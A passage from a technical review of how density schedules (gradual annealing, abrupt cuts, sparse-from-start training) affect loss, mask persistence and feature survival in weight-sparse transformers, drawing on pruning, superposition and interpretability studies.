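| Cubic ramp over the first half | 0.126 |
| Geometric ramp over the first half | 0.073 |
| Dense for the first 1%, then one abrupt cut | 0.011 |
| Sparse from the start | 0.001 |

If the rule held here, the dense model that matches a linearly annealed model's loss would be twice as large as the one that matches a cubic ramp's, and about 250 times as large as the one that matches sparse-from-start training. Under the rule, a linear ramp over the first half of training and an abrupt cut after the first quarter would reach the same loss. If that prediction were right, researchers could use those two schedules to compare gradual and abrupt sparsification at equal loss without further adjustment.

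But nobody seems to have tested the rule near these densities. The lowest average density in the fit is about 0.4, and its sparsest models keep 20% of their prunable weights, 200 times the target density here. Average densities of 0.251 and 0.126 are below the tested range, and the average for sparse-from-start training is 400 times lower than the lowest tested.

The rule may not extend that far. Gao and colleagues reported that schedules with a rapid early drop reached a similar loss to long anneals, even though their average density was presumably much lower. If a model spends half its training at a density of 0.1%, its loss probably also depends heavily on how well it adapts to that density, and an average dominated by the dense phase doesn't measure this.

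### Extreme sparsity in pretrained language models

Some of the clearest evidence that abrupt cuts become more harmful at higher sparsity comes from pruning models that have already finished dense training. *Hidden in Plain Sight* reports experiments at up to 99% sparsity on models including LLaMA-2-7B, a 7-billion-parameter language model. Its method, BEST, raises sparsity along a cubic curve over the first half of a 4,000-step run, cutting weights every 40 steps, then trains the remaining weights with a fixed mask. The main comparison is with SparseGPT, which uses a small sample of text to choose which weights to remove in a single cut. To make the comparison fair, the SparseGPT models then train on 524 million tokens, the same number as BEST.

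At 99% sparsity, BEST reached a perplexity of 19.67 on WikiText-2, a standard collection of Wikipedia text, compared with 35.53 for SparseGPT with retraining. The original dense model scored 5.47, so both methods made the model much worse. The methods also choose weights differently. BEST uses each weight's size and a running average of its squared gradient to estimate how much removing it would raise the loss, then compares these estimates across the entire network.

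A third version uses BEST's scoring method but makes the whole cut at once before retraining, which separates the effect of the schedule from that of the choice of weights.

| Method | Cut | Perplexity at 70% sparsity | At 90% | At 99% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SparseGPT with retraining | Single | 7.74 | 13.41 | 35.53 |
| BEST's scoring with retraining | Single | 7.53 | 14.11 | 28.35 |
| BEST | Cubic ramp | 7.52 | 11.60 | 19.67 |

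(The single-cut figures for BEST's scoring at 70% and 99% come from adding the reported differences to BEST's perplexity.)

The schedule makes almost no difference at 70% sparsity, but at 99%, replacing the ramp with a single cut raises perplexity by 8.68, which is 55% of the gap between BEST and SparseGPT. In terms of loss, the schedule accounts for about 0.37 of the 0.59 gap, or 62%. The remaining 38% comes from other differences between the methods, including how they choose weights.

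The results at 90% complicate this division. With a single cut, BEST's scoring does worse than SparseGPT, but with a ramp it does better. How well the scoring works seems to depend on the schedule, probably because BEST recalculates its scores before each of its 50 cuts, after the surviving weights have had time to adjust. The schedule therefore helps by improving the choice of mask as well as by moving the network to it more gradually.

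A smaller experiment compares two gradual ramps on OPT-125M, a language model with 125 million parameters. At 70% sparsity, the cubic ramp gave a WikiText-2 perplexity of 30.77, against 31.64 for the linear ramp. The gap was wider at 90% sparsity, where the cubic ramp gave 43.84 and the linear ramp 47.51. Both ramps lasted 2,000 steps, but in the 90% runs the linear ramp spent about 220 steps below 20% density, while the cubic ramp spent about 960. The cubic ramp raised the loss more early on but still reached a lower final perplexity, as one would expect if the sparse end of the ramp is the hard part.

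The average-density rule would predict the opposite result, because at 90% sparsity the linear schedule had an average density of 0.33 over the whole run, compared with about 0.21 for the cubic one. The rule describes models trained from scratch, so this result doesn't refute it, but does show that a higher average density doesn't always lead to a lower loss. The experiment stopped at 90% sparsity, and its reported results don't include variation between random seeds. I would expect the cubic ramp's advantage to grow at a density of 0.1%, where the linear ramp is far more abrupt near the end, but that extrapolates far beyond the experiment.

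The best learning rate also depended on sparsity. For LLaMA-2-7B, the rate used at 99% sparsity was ten times the rate at 70%, which agrees with what Gao and colleagues found. Raising the learning rate too slowly also hurt the OPT-125M models, because they reached high sparsity before the rate was high enough for them to recover.

All of these models had finished pretraining before pruning began, so the results can help show how quickly to reduce density, but not whether a network needs a dense phase at all. The models were also retrained only briefly. RigL caught up with gradual pruning when it was trained for more steps, and a model pruned all at once might likewise reach a lower loss with longer retraining.

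### What the loss leaves out

These studies measured loss, perplexity and accuracy, and none of them extracted circuits or examined how the networks did their tasks. Models with nearly equal losses can differ in ways that an average doesn't show. In the larger pair that Jin and colleagues trained, the sparse model averaged 42.42 on five benchmarks and the dense one averaged 42.45. But the sparse model was 1.9 points better at predicting the last word of a passage and 1.6 points worse on a set of hard science questions. Those differences could be noise, or the two models could be computing their answers differently, and benchmark scores alone can't show which.

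## How can earlier density affect which weights survive?

Two models with the same loss can compute their outputs differently, but a density schedule can cause such a difference only if something from the earlier, denser network lasts until the end of training. It isn't obvious that anything does last. Gao and colleagues choose the surviving weights afresh at every step, and weights set to zero still receive gradients. After a standard anneal, half of training remains, which seems like enough time to replace every connection.

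In practice, the update rule can make it hard for an excluded weight to return. The difficulty depends on the density and the learning rate, and the schedule sets both.

### The re-entry condition

After each optimizer update, top-k masking keeps only the weights in a matrix whose magnitude is at least τ, the k-th largest. A zeroed weight starts each step from zero, so it returns only if a single update moves it by at least τ.

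AdamW limits how large the update can be. For each weight it keeps a running average of recent gradients, m, and of squared gradients, v. A zeroed weight then moves by

Δ = η · m / (√v + ε)

where η is the learning rate and ε is a small constant. (AdamW also applies weight decay, which shrinks every weight slightly, but a zero has nothing to shrink.) If gᵢ is the gradient from i steps ago, the averages are

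m = (1 − β₁) Σ β₁ⁱ gᵢ and v = (1 − β₂) Σ β₂ⁱ gᵢ²

and the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality limits m for any given v:

|m| / √v ≤ (1 − β₁) / √[(1 − β₂)(1 − β₁²/β₂)]

Gao and colleagues use β₁ = 0.9 and β₂ = 0.95, which makes the right-hand side 0.1 / √(0.05 × 0.147), or about 1.17. This ignores bias correction, an adjustment that matters only near the start of training. A zeroed weight can therefore move by at most 1.17η in one step. If τ is larger than that, no gradient, however large, can bring the weight back.

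Most updates are well below the limit. A steady gradient moves the weight by about η, and reaching 1.17η requires a gradient that grows by nearly 6% at every step. A gradient of constant size whose sign varies at random typically moves the weight by only 0.23η. ε lowers these figures because Gao and colleagues set it to 0.1, ten million times the usual default. With a steady gradient of 0.1, the update is half of η, and with a gradient of 0.01 it is an eleventh of η. A large ε therefore favors excluded weights with strong gradients, whereas with a tiny ε a weak but steady gradient would move a weight just as far as a strong one.

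### A worked example

Suppose the learning rate is 0.01, τ is 0.025, and an excluded weight has a steady gradient of 0.4. Each update is then 0.01 × 0.4 / 0.5 = 0.008. The table compares top-k masking with a method that stores the values of excluded weights.

| Step | Zeroed weight after its update | After masking | Remembered weight after its update | In use? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.008 | 0 | 0.008 | No |
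| 2 | 0.008 | 0 | 0.016 | No |
| 3 | 0.008 | 0 | 0.024 | No |
| 4 | 0.008 | 0 | 0.032 | Yes |

The weight whose value is kept enters the network on the fourth step, while the zeroed weight never enters, even though its gradient has pointed the same way throughout. AdamW's averages preserve the recent gradients, but masking erases the weight's accumulated change.

A stronger gradient wouldn't bring the weight back, because an update at this learning rate can't exceed 0.0117. Quadrupling the learning rate would, since a single update would then be 0.032. The weight could also return if τ fell. Weight decay of 0.1 shrinks the surviving weights by 0.1% per step at this learning rate, so if gradients stopped offsetting the decay, the weakest survivors would take about 1,140 steps to fall from 0.025 to 0.008.

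The same condition affects surviving weights that need to change sign. To go from positive to negative, a weight has to pass through the range below τ, where masking will usually set it to zero. It then needs a single update of at least τ to survive as a negative weight. In a dense network, it could cross zero without being masked. Signs matter in the quote-closing circuit, for example, which uses them to tell the two kinds of quote apart. *Sign-In to the Lottery* (2025) reports related evidence from an image classifier at 90% sparsity, where a method that alternates dense and sparse phases found the correct sign flips early in training. The paper's own method, which changes how the network represents its weights, enabled more flips later in training.

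### Methods with a longer memory

*Top-KAST* (Jayakumar, Pascanu and colleagues, 2021) treats some excluded weights like those on the right-hand side of the table. Weights just below the threshold keep their values between steps and can grow until they pass it. Jayakumar and colleagues still worried about a "rich-get-richer" effect, in which the weights that happen to be active at initialization stay active because the others never grow large enough. They expected this problem to be worse at high sparsity, and added a penalty that shrinks the active weights so that others can replace them.

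*Sparse-BitNet* (2026) trains language models whose weights are limited to −1, 0 and 1. It stores a full-precision version of every weight and updates all of them. At every step, it recalculates a mask that keeps the six largest of every eight weights. When the researchers blocked updates to the excluded weights, fewer connections changed and the mask froze too early. The rule that Gao and colleagues use falls between these two versions because excluded weights receive updates but can't accumulate them.

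Regrowth methods avoid the threshold by reserving places for new connections. RigL fills them with the weights that have the largest gradients, while an older method, SET, chooses weights at random. Under top-k masking with zeroing, a new connection has one step to grow before the next mask update can remove it, whereas in the experiments of *Interspace Pruning* (2022) it had 1,500 steps under SET and 4,000 under RigL.

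### What the schedule does to the threshold

Lowering density raises the cutoff τ, because fewer weights can stay above it. If the weights in a matrix follow a bell curve, τ is 0.67 standard deviations at 50% density and 3.29 at 0.1%. The surviving weights probably also grow, since fewer connections have to carry the same signal. If inputs add up like independent random numbers, a neuron that keeps a thousandth of its connections needs weights about 32 times as large to receive an equally strong signal.

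The learning rate rises by the same factor of 32 in Gao and colleagues' recipe. The ratio of τ to the learning rate measures how hard it is for a weight to return. The table shows how this ratio changes under these idealized assumptions. Each column sets the ratio to 1 at 50% density and omits the ordinary warmup and decay.

| Density | Weights keep their spread, fixed rate | Weights keep their spread, scaled rate | Weights grow, fixed rate | Weights grow, scaled rate |
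|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 10% | 2.4 | 1.1 | 5.5 | 2.4 |
| 1% | 3.8 | 0.5 | 27 | 3.8 |
| 0.1% | 4.9 | 0.2 | 109 | 4.9 |

With a fixed learning rate, it becomes 5 to 109 times harder for a removed weight to return as density falls from 50% to 0.1%. With the scaled rate, it becomes at most 5 times harder and might become easier.

This suggests a more specific reason why annealing improved the loss only when the learning rate rose as density fell. An unscaled rate that suits the dense start may leave the sparse network stuck with connections selected when it was much denser. A model trained sparse from the start avoids this problem because its learning rate can be tuned for a single density. Gao and colleagues don't offer this explanation, which is an inference from the update rule. Their tests can't confirm it because they report loss rather than mask changes.

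Once density stops falling, τ may not move much. *Sparse Weight Activation Training* (2020) found that the k-th largest value stayed roughly constant during training, and that recalculating it only once every 100 iterations still kept sparsity close to a 90% target. But the learning rate keeps changing, and its final decay makes it gradually harder for zeroed weights to return. If the ordinary part of the schedule falls linearly to zero over the whole run, the learning rate at 90% of training is a fifth of its value at the halfway point, and the largest weight that a zeroed weight can displace is also a fifth as large. Weight decay slows down too, so the surviving weights barely shrink.

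The half of training that follows a standard anneal is therefore less useful for rewiring than its length suggests, because most of the opportunity to rewire comes soon after the ramp ends. An 80% anneal leaves even less opportunity. Under the same assumption, its learning rate when it reaches the target density is only 40% of the rate when a 50% anneal does. Its final mask should depend more on the ramp, even though the ramp is slower.

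### What each route locks in

Under gradual annealing, training re-ranks the weights thousands of times, and the surviving weights adjust between cuts. A connection that matters little in a dense network can become important as its neighbors are removed, and it may grow in time to avoid the next cut. But a connection that was excluded early has to get past τ to return, even if it would be ideal in the final network. Suppose a dense model spreads a feature over five channels, but the best sparse model would store it in a sixth. Annealing can easily reduce the five channels to one, but moving the feature to the sixth requires new connections that start from zero.

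The end of the ramp should matter most, because τ rises fastest there relative to the number of survivors, and a linear ramp gives weights little time to adjust at that stage. *Weight sparse circuits may be interpretable yet unfaithful* used an exponential ramp (the geometric ramp described earlier) instead of a linear one in its replication because it slightly improved the loss. Its models went down to densities between 1 in 64 and 1 in 500. The improvement in loss fits the idea that weights need time at the sparse end, but it doesn't show whether the mask or the circuits changed.

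Abrupt sparsification ranks the weights once, according to what they do in the dense network, and sets a weight just below the cutoff to zero along with the weakest ones. The loss then jumps, and many excluded weights may receive strong, consistent gradients, but AdamW limits their updates however large the loss becomes. After a sudden increase in gradient, the first update is at most about 0.45η, where η is the learning rate, and updates take around ten steps to reach η. This leaves some room to correct the mask if the cut comes early, while the learning rate is high, but almost none if it comes near the end of training.

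Sparse-from-start training with a changing mask begins with the weights that have the largest initial values, so chance determines which connections are active first. Warmup starts the learning rate near zero, which makes these connections hard to displace at first. By the time the learning rate is high enough for other weights to enter, the original connections have had time to adapt to one another. The random initialization could then influence the final circuits, as the dense phase does in an annealed model. A high enough learning rate could erase much of this influence.

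### Dead neurons

Some weights can't return even when τ is low, because they receive no gradient. The gradient on a neuron's input weights passes through its output weights, and the gradient on its output weights is proportional to its activation. If a neuron has lost all its outputs but still activates, gradients can restore an output. If it has lost all its inputs and has no bias, its activation is zero, but gradients passing through its remaining outputs can still restore an input. If it then loses those outputs too, neither its input nor its output weights receive a gradient, and the neuron is dead.

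When a neuron loses all its output weights, its input weights get no gradient, so weight decay can shrink them until they fall below τ. Gao and colleagues report that their procedure produces many dead neurons, and they believe it explores possible masks less efficiently than it could.

The schedule could change how many neurons die. During an anneal, a neuron that loses some connections has time to strengthen the rest before the next cut. An abrupt cut doesn't allow time for this, and if the neurons' weights differ in overall size, it may remove every connection from those with smaller weights. Starting sparse removes connections at random. In a layer with 2,048 residual channels and a density of 0.1%, each neuron would have about two inputs and two outputs on average. If their positions were independent, about 13% of neurons would start with no inputs and about 13% with no outputs. Both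 groups include the 1.7% with neither. Only neurons with neither would be cut off from gradients immediately, but the others would be at risk of dying.

Gao and colleagues' rule of keeping at least four nonzero weights per neuron or attention channel reduces this difference between schedules. It also makes it easier for a zeroed weight to return if its neuron is at the minimum, because it presumably has to exceed only that neuron's fourth-largest weight rather than τ. At the width and density in the previous example, a neuron has only about four nonzero weights in total, so the rule would use up nearly all the nonzero weights allowed, even if it counts inputs and outputs together. In wider models, the rule leaves more of them free to go elsewhere.

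Gao and colleagues found that the rule increases the loss and has an unclear effect on interpretability, and they aren't sure they would use it again. They suspect that it keeps irrelevant neurons alive, which could make randomly chosen nodes look less monosemantic. Researchers who count these neurons when comparing schedules could mistake an effect of the rule for an effect of the schedule. Gao and colleagues don't report the number of dead neurons for different schedules.

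### Do masks keep changing?

Earlier density might have no lasting influence if the mask changes enough after the ramp. The scaled learning rate peaks as the ramp ends, so connections should be easiest to replace then. At 0.1% density, there are also 999 excluded weights for every surviving one. If the excluded weights' gradients had random signs and were large compared with ε, roughly one in a thousand would receive an update above 0.7η by chance, or about one for each surviving weight. Surviving weights smaller than 0.7η would then quickly be replaced by weights that had received these random updates.

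But surviving weights several times larger than η would be safe from this competition for at least a few steps, and for much longer if gradients support them. The strong connections could therefore stay in place while the weakest ones constantly change. Suppose 0.1% of the mask changes at each step. If every connection is equally likely to be replaced, less than 1% of the original ones remain untouched after 5,000 steps. If all the changes happen among the weakest tenth, at least 90% remain untouched. Measuring only how much the mask changes from one step to the next can't distinguish these cases.

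Recent studies of language models measure how much the mask differs from the previous one (the flip rate) and from the first one (the initial flip rate). *CAST* (2025) reports a higher initial flip rate than an earlier method, SR-STE, with wide exploration early in training and a stable mask near the end. *Pruning Large Language Models with Semi-Structural Adaptive Sparse Training* (2024) found a similar pattern when retraining GPT-2, measuring the mask every ten batches. Its annealed version of SR-STE changed more of the mask overall but was more stable by the end. Both findings suggest that training can move far from its first mask and still settle on a final one. However, neither study compares density schedules like those Gao and colleagues use.

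A high flip rate can come from the same few connections repeatedly replacing each other. *Accelerating Transformer Pre-training with 2:4 Sparsity* (2024), which keeps two of every four weights, found that small blocks of weights could switch back and forth between two masks with nearly equal scores. Blocks with the smallest gap between the two scores tended to flip most often. Ordinary decay on the weights didn't stop the switching in BERT-base, a small language model, but applying the decay through the gradients did.

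*Accurate Neural Network Pruning Requires Rethinking Sparse Optimization* (2023) compared masks saved ten epochs apart during 1,000-epoch runs at 95% and 98% sparsity. It measured overlap as the number of connections in both masks divided by the number in either. Standard gradual pruning never restores a connection, so its mask can only shrink. AC/DC, which alternates dense and sparse phases, explored more masks, and the researchers suggest that this may explain its better performance.

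Jayakumar and colleagues found stronger evidence of persistence in Top-KAST. Masks compared 5,000 steps apart became more stable as training went on. Only about 5% of the initially unused weights were ever used, and most of the change came early. Results were comparable when they recalculated the mask only once every 100 steps. Top-KAST lets some excluded weights build up their values, so masks might change even less when masking resets those weights to zero. The comparison is only suggestive, because this effect depends on the learning rate and Top-KAST trains at constant density.

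None of these measurements covers a weight-sparse transformer at 0.1% density with zeroed weights. The most useful missing measurement is the overlap between the mask at the end of the ramp and the mask at the end of training. Two random masks at that density would overlap by only about 0.05%, so even modest persistence would be easy to detect. High overlap would show that the connections chosen during the ramp mostly last, while low overlap would make it less likely that the schedule affects circuits through the mask. The schedule could still affect them through the values of the surviving weights.

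## Do features formed while a model is dense survive sparsification?

By the time density falls, the model has learned features as well as connections, and has assigned those features to channels and neurons. There are two plausible accounts of how sparsification affects them. In the first, the dense model can search freely for good features, and sparsification only has to separate them, which would favor a long dense phase. In the second, the dense model learns its features in superposition, and they stay that way in the sparse model because its other weights have already adapted to them. This would favor a short dense phase or none.

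Some of the evidence comes from models with dense weights but sparse attention or sparse activations. Attention sparsity limits how many earlier tokens each token reads from. Korznikov and colleagues used activation sparsity. These results apply to density schedules only by analogy.

### Two features and one channel

The standard theory of superposition comes from Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022), in *Toy Models of Superposition*. They trained tiny networks to squeeze a list of features into a smaller number of channels and then recover the list:

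h = Wx and x′ = ReLU(Wᵀh + b)

Here x is the list of features, h the channels, x′ the reconstruction, and b a set of biases. ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero. Each feature is usually zero and otherwise takes a random value between 0 and 1.

Suppose there are two equally important features but only one channel, and each feature is active with probability p, independently of the other. The network has two main options:

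- It can store the first feature and ignore the second. Its best guess for the second is the average value, p/2, which gives an expected squared error of p/3 − p²/4.
- It can store the two features as opposites, with W = [1, −1]. When only one is active, ReLU removes the unwanted negative value and the reconstruction is perfect. When both are active, they partly cancel, and each reconstruction is wrong by the smaller of the two values. The expected squared error is p²/3.

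Sharing the channel gives a lower error whenever p is below 4/7, though tuning the biases for the shared arrangement could move this crossover slightly. If each feature is active 5% of the time, the error is about 0.0008 with sharing and 0.0160 without it, a 19-fold difference. Elhage and colleagues saw the same pattern in trained networks, which switched abruptly between giving a feature its own channel and making it share.

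With a second channel, the network no longer needs to share. The table shows three ways it could arrange its weights.

| Arrangement | Weights into channel 1 | Weights into channel 2 | Nonzero weights | Expected error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate | 1, 0 | 0, 1 | 2 | 0 |
| Rotated | 0.8, −0.6 | 0.6, 0.8 | 4 | 0 |
| Shared | 1, −1 | 0, 0 | 2 | p²/3 |

The separate and rotated arrangements both reconstruct the features perfectly, so training a dense network does not favor the separate one. If the density then falls until only two of the four weights can be nonzero, top-k masking keeps the two weights of 0.8 in the rotated arrangement, and training can raise them to 1. The network has learned the right features in the dense phase, and sparsification has given each one its own channel, as the first account predicts.

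The shared arrangement already has only two nonzero weights, so masking does not change it. Limiting the number of connections does not discourage two features from sharing a channel if separating them would take just as many connections.

A dense network could fix this problem during training. The weights into its second channel might be tiny, but they would rarely be exactly zero. Sharing a channel causes errors whenever both features are active, so training would strengthen the second feature's connection to the empty channel. Once the mask holds both of that channel's weights at zero, they receive no gradient, like the weights of a dead neuron. The overlap becomes permanent only if it still exists at that point, so a longer dense phase helps in this example.

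The example favors the dense phase because it includes a spare channel. When a model has many more useful features than channels, having features share channels can be the best solution even for a dense network, and more dense training won't remove the sharing. Sparsification removes weights without adding channels, so the model has to keep sharing or drop some features. In that case, training sparse from the start might give cleaner features, because connections are limited from the first step and the model may never learn features it has too few weights to connect. Its loss would probably be higher for the same reason.

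The rotated arrangement also shows how an abrupt cut could damage a feature. Suppose a dense model spreads a feature almost evenly over 100 channels, with a weight of about 0.1 in each. Cutting it to a single channel keeps only about 1% of the feature's squared strength, and which channel remains depends on small differences between the weights. Annealing could allow training to concentrate the feature in fewer channels before the others are cut.

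### When does the sharing start?

If the overlap forms late in dense training, a short dense phase might provide useful features that don't overlap much. Elhage and colleagues ask whether superposition appears early or late but don't answer it in general. One of their examples suggests that it appears late. They trained a network to store six features in three channels. The features formed two groups of three, and those in the same group tended to occur together. The network first learned a linear approximation that merged the related features, then separated them into a more complicated arrangement in which they shared channels. Cutting density during the first stage would leave the sparse model with a few coarse averages rather than many overlapping features.

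In the same example, some runs took different routes to what seemed to be the same final arrangement, which suggests that the route may not matter. But runs don't always converge this way. When Elhage and colleagues added a ReLU to the hidden layer, they trained 1,000 copies of each small network and displayed the one with the lowest loss. Typical solutions were often similar to the best ones, but some runs evidently got stuck in worse arrangements.

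*Engineering Monosemanticity in Toy Models* (2022) reports stronger evidence of path dependence. Its toy model can settle into minima with one feature per neuron (monosemantic) or several (polysemantic), and the training path affects which it reaches. The paper also found that making features rarer made neurons more monosemantic, whereas Elhage and colleagues found the reverse in their models. Toy results can evidently depend on the setup, so they are more useful for showing that a mechanism is possible than for predicting how large its effect will be in a language model.

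### Sharing by chance

Features can also share a neuron when there are enough neurons for each to have its own. *What Causes Polysemanticity?* (Lecomte et al., 2024) calls this incidental polysemanticity. Random starting weights may link two unrelated features most strongly to the same neuron, and training then strengthens both links.

Their main example has n features and at least as many neurons, m. A penalty on activity pushes each feature to use only one neuron, usually the one with the largest starting weight. Any two features have a 1/m chance of sharing their strongest neuron, and there are n(n − 1)/2 pairs of features. In about half of these collisions, the two weights have the same sign, so the features interfere and one has to move. Both features can stay when the signs are opposite, which leaves roughly n²/(4m) polysemantic neurons. With 256 features, that is about 64 neurons in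 a layer of 256, but only about 4 in a layer of 4,096. Their experiments matched this trend.

The penalty is on activations, but the result applies to weights too, because each training input contains a single feature and the hidden-layer activity it causes is exactly that feature's list of weights. Lecomte and colleagues also found that noise in the neurons can cause incidental polysemanticity without this kind of penalty.

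The surviving collisions use the shared arrangement from the earlier table, with weights of 1 and −1. That arrangement has an expected error of p²/3 when the two features are active independently, but no error if they never occur together. The training data in the main example never contains two features at once, so separating them would not reduce the error. In text, most pairs of unrelated features rarely occur together, but few never do, so training might remove many of these collisions given enough time.

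A random sparse mask doesn't make the initial collisions more common. As long as every feature starts with at least one connection, each neuron is equally likely to have the largest weight for a given feature, so two features still share their strongest neuron with probability 1/m. However, masking later makes it harder for colliding features to separate in a network that is sparse from the start.

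With gradual annealing, the competition between neurons mostly happens later, when density falls. By then, dense training may have moved features that often occur together onto different neurons. Features that almost never occur together would still share a neuron at about the chance rate. Incidental polysemanticity is therefore a modest reason to expect a dense phase to produce cleaner circuits, and the advantage should shrink as models get wider.

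Finding fewer polysemantic neurons under one schedule wouldn't explain why there were fewer. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026), a review, points out that a neuron may respond to several features because the layer has too little room for them or because of an accident of training, and that its responses don't show which. Showing that a layer represents more features than it has dimensions requires counting the features that can be recovered from it. The cause matters because a wider model might fix the first problem and a different schedule the second.

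### Large connections that do harm

Sparsification also requires choosing which connections between features to keep. Top-k masking keeps the largest weights on the assumption that they matter most, but superposition can produce large connections that are useless or harmful, called interference weights. *A Toy Model of Interference Weights* (Olah, Turner and Conerly, 2025) studied them in toy networks, and *Characterizing interference weights in a tiny language model* (Turner, Wu and Batson, 2026) found them in a trained transformer.

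Their model has one layer, 256 residual channels and 2.9 million parameters. They rewrote it as about 331 million direct connections, or "virtual weights", between tokens, positions, features and predictions, by multiplying the matrices between each pair. The largest virtual weight from the token "IN" to a predicted token is to "utions", which never follows "IN" in the training data. Because thousands of tokens and features share 256 channels, strengthening a useful connection can accidentally create a spurious one like this.

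Turner and colleagues estimated how much each virtual weight changes the model's output, then removed those with the smallest effects. Removing 70% raised the loss by only about 0.01, and removing 85% raised it by about 0.07. Removing the virtual weights with the smallest magnitudes raised the loss far more, because helpful and harmful ones occur at every size.

But top-k masking ranks stored weights, and each stored weight contributes to many virtual weights. Removing one can eliminate both useful and harmful connections, so even a perfect score for each virtual weight wouldn't directly determine a mask. This is a reason to doubt that one abrupt cut can extract the good part of a dense model without much retraining.

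From a sample of virtual weights, Turner and colleagues estimated that preserving 90% of the total helpful effect would require about 2.4% of them, and preserving 99% would require 13.6%. Those shares are about 8 million and 45 million connections, while the original model has only 2.9 million parameters. A sparse network with a similar parameter count therefore couldn't give each of those connections its own weight. It would need a better set of features, or it would lose some of what the dense model learned.

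All of this describes a single dense model at the end of training. Turner and colleagues did not sparsify and retrain it, so they show that useful connections are hard to separate from interference, but not whether a later sparse model inherits the interference.

### What pruning does to a language model's features

Borobia, Seguí-Mas and Tormo-Carbó (2026), in *How Pruning Reshapes Features*, looked for surviving features directly. They pruned three language models with 1 to 2 billion parameters, removing up to 60% of the weights in one step without retraining. They compared magnitude pruning with Wanda, which scores each weight by its size multiplied by the typical size of the input it receives.

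To find features, they trained sparse autoencoders on the dense and pruned models. A sparse autoencoder is a separate network that rewrites a model's activations as a combination of a few entries from a large dictionary, and researchers treat each entry as a feature. The autoencoder has sparse activations, but it is used here only for measurement. They counted a dense-model feature as surviving if its entry and one in the pruned model's dictionary were each other's closest match, with a cosine similarity of at least 0.7, where 1 means an identical direction. The table shows the results for Gemma 3 1B, whose dense version had a perplexity of 64.2.

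| Weights removed | Features surviving, magnitude | Perplexity, magnitude | Features surviving, Wanda | Perplexity, Wanda |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 73.2% | 93.8 | 83.9% | 286 |
| 30% | 52.1% | 333 | 66.9% | 822 |
| 60% | 1.2% | Over 1,000,000 | 17.3% | 110,751 |

Wanda preserved more features than magnitude pruning at every sparsity, and its advantage was larger in Gemma 2 2B, where 79.4% of features survived at 30% sparsity, compared with 21.3% for magnitude pruning. But in Gemma 3, perplexity at 20% and 30% sparsity was much worse with Wanda than with magnitude pruning, contrary to the paper's statement that Wanda consistently performed better. A model can apparently keep more of its features, by this measure, while predicting text less well.

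Surprisingly, rare features survived more often than common ones in all three models. After magnitude pruning removed 30% of Gemma 3's weights, 76.0% of the rarest fifth of features survived, compared with 14.6% of the most common fifth. Borobia and colleagues suggest that common features depend on weights that many features share, while rare features use more specialized weights that pruning is less likely to disrupt together. If so, sparsification could preferentially keep the specialized features that make circuits easier to read.

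The measurement has a problem, though. When Borobia and colleagues trained two autoencoders on the same model from different random seeds, only 1.1% to 3.9% of the features matched, so it is strange that autoencoders for two different models matched on 73%. They take this gap as evidence that their survival rates reflect real effects of pruning. But they used seed 0 as the reference for comparisons between models, and if the autoencoders for both models started from that seed, many features may match only because they had the same initial weights.

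The autoencoders' shared starting point could also explain part of the result for rare features. A rarely active dictionary entry receives few substantial updates, so it may stay close to its starting direction in both autoencoders. This can't explain the whole result, because survival still falls steeply as pruning removes more weights. Training the dense and pruned models' autoencoders from different seeds would show how much of the effect remains without a shared starting point.

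A second experiment avoids this problem by using one existing dictionary for both models. The official autoencoder for the dense Gemma 3 model left 1.1% of the variance in that model's activations unexplained. This rose to only 2.4% after Wanda removed half of the weights, and to 7.7% after magnitude pruning. Most of the directions the dense model used therefore remained in use after pruning. But the Wanda-pruned model had a perplexity of 34,020, so its activations could resemble the original's even though its predictions were useless.

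Borobia and colleagues also tested whether surviving features affect the model's output more. They removed one feature at a time from the autoencoder's reconstruction, inserted the result into the model and measured how far the output moved from the original. In dense Gemma 3, the average change was 0.695 for the features with the best matches and 0.696 for those with the worst. They conclude that survival doesn't predict importance. However, the autoencoder missed about 37% of the variance in these activations, so most of the measured change may come from inserting an imperfect reconstruction, which would hide any difference between features.

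The study compares models before and after an abrupt cut in density, and it doesn't test any other way of reaching the same density. Its sparsest models also keep 40% of their weights, which makes them 400 times as dense as Gao and colleagues' sparsest models. Retraining after the cut could restore some of the lost features or replace the surviving ones, and that stage matters most for a weight-sparse transformer.

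### Pruned image models

An older study, *Dissecting Pruned Neural Networks* (2019), did include retraining. Frankle and Bau pruned the ResNet-50 image classifier using the lottery ticket procedure, which resets the surviving weights to their values from the beginning of training or soon after and trains them again. They then used network dissection to count the units that recognized concepts people can name. Pruning did not change this count until it removed so many weights that accuracy began to fall, and it did not make the network more interpretable.

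The reset erased the values of the fully trained weights, so the pruned network had to relearn most of its features. The mask still contained information about which connections had been useful. The result shows that a sparse network can recover about the same number of interpretable units, but they need not be the original ones.

The mask can carry some features by itself. *Concept-Monitor* (2023) reset an image model's surviving weights to their initial random values after each round of pruning, then examined the neurons before retraining them. Some neurons already responded to simple concepts such as colors, and some that had been uninterpretable after the first round became interpretable by the fourth. Training had affected these neurons only by determining which of their random weights to remove. A sparse model could inherit features from a dense phase this way even if later training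 completely changed the surviving weights.

Frankle and Bau's finding that sparsity doesn't improve interpretability doesn't necessarily conflict with the much smaller circuits that Gao and colleagues found, because the two studies measure different things. Network dissection counts recognizable units but doesn't measure the connections between them, so it could give the same score to two networks with very different circuits. Like the language-model study, Frankle and Bau's study compares pruned networks with a dense original, and it doesn't test whether reducing density gradually rather than abruptly would change the count.

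### Making attention sparse after dense training

The best evidence that a finished dense model can still reorganize comes from work on attention sparsity. In *Sparse Attention Post-Training for Mechanistic Interpretability*, Draye, Lei and colleagues (2026) continued training the language models GPT-2 and OLMo-7B while reducing the number of connections between tokens. They gave every possible connection in each attention head a gate that opens or closes depending on the query and key. Training minimized the expected number of open gates while holding the loss near a chosen target.

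| Model | Loss before | Loss after | Attention connections in use |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 3.48 | 3.501 | 0.22% |
| OLMo-7B | 2.24 | 2.287 | 0.44% |

GPT-2 processed passages of 64 tokens in this experiment, so an average head used fewer than ten connections per passage. The losses rose, but the increase was small compared with the reduction in connections.

Draye and colleagues then looked for the smallest set of components that could explain 90% of each model's preference for the right answer over a wrong one, adding components in order of their individual effects. When GPT-2 had to copy a letter from earlier in the text, the dense model needed 61 attention heads and the sparse one needed 9, most of which had a cleaner copying pattern. Across their other tests on the two models, circuits in the sparse models had 1.4 to 4.5 times fewer heads and 5.4 to 97 times fewer connections.

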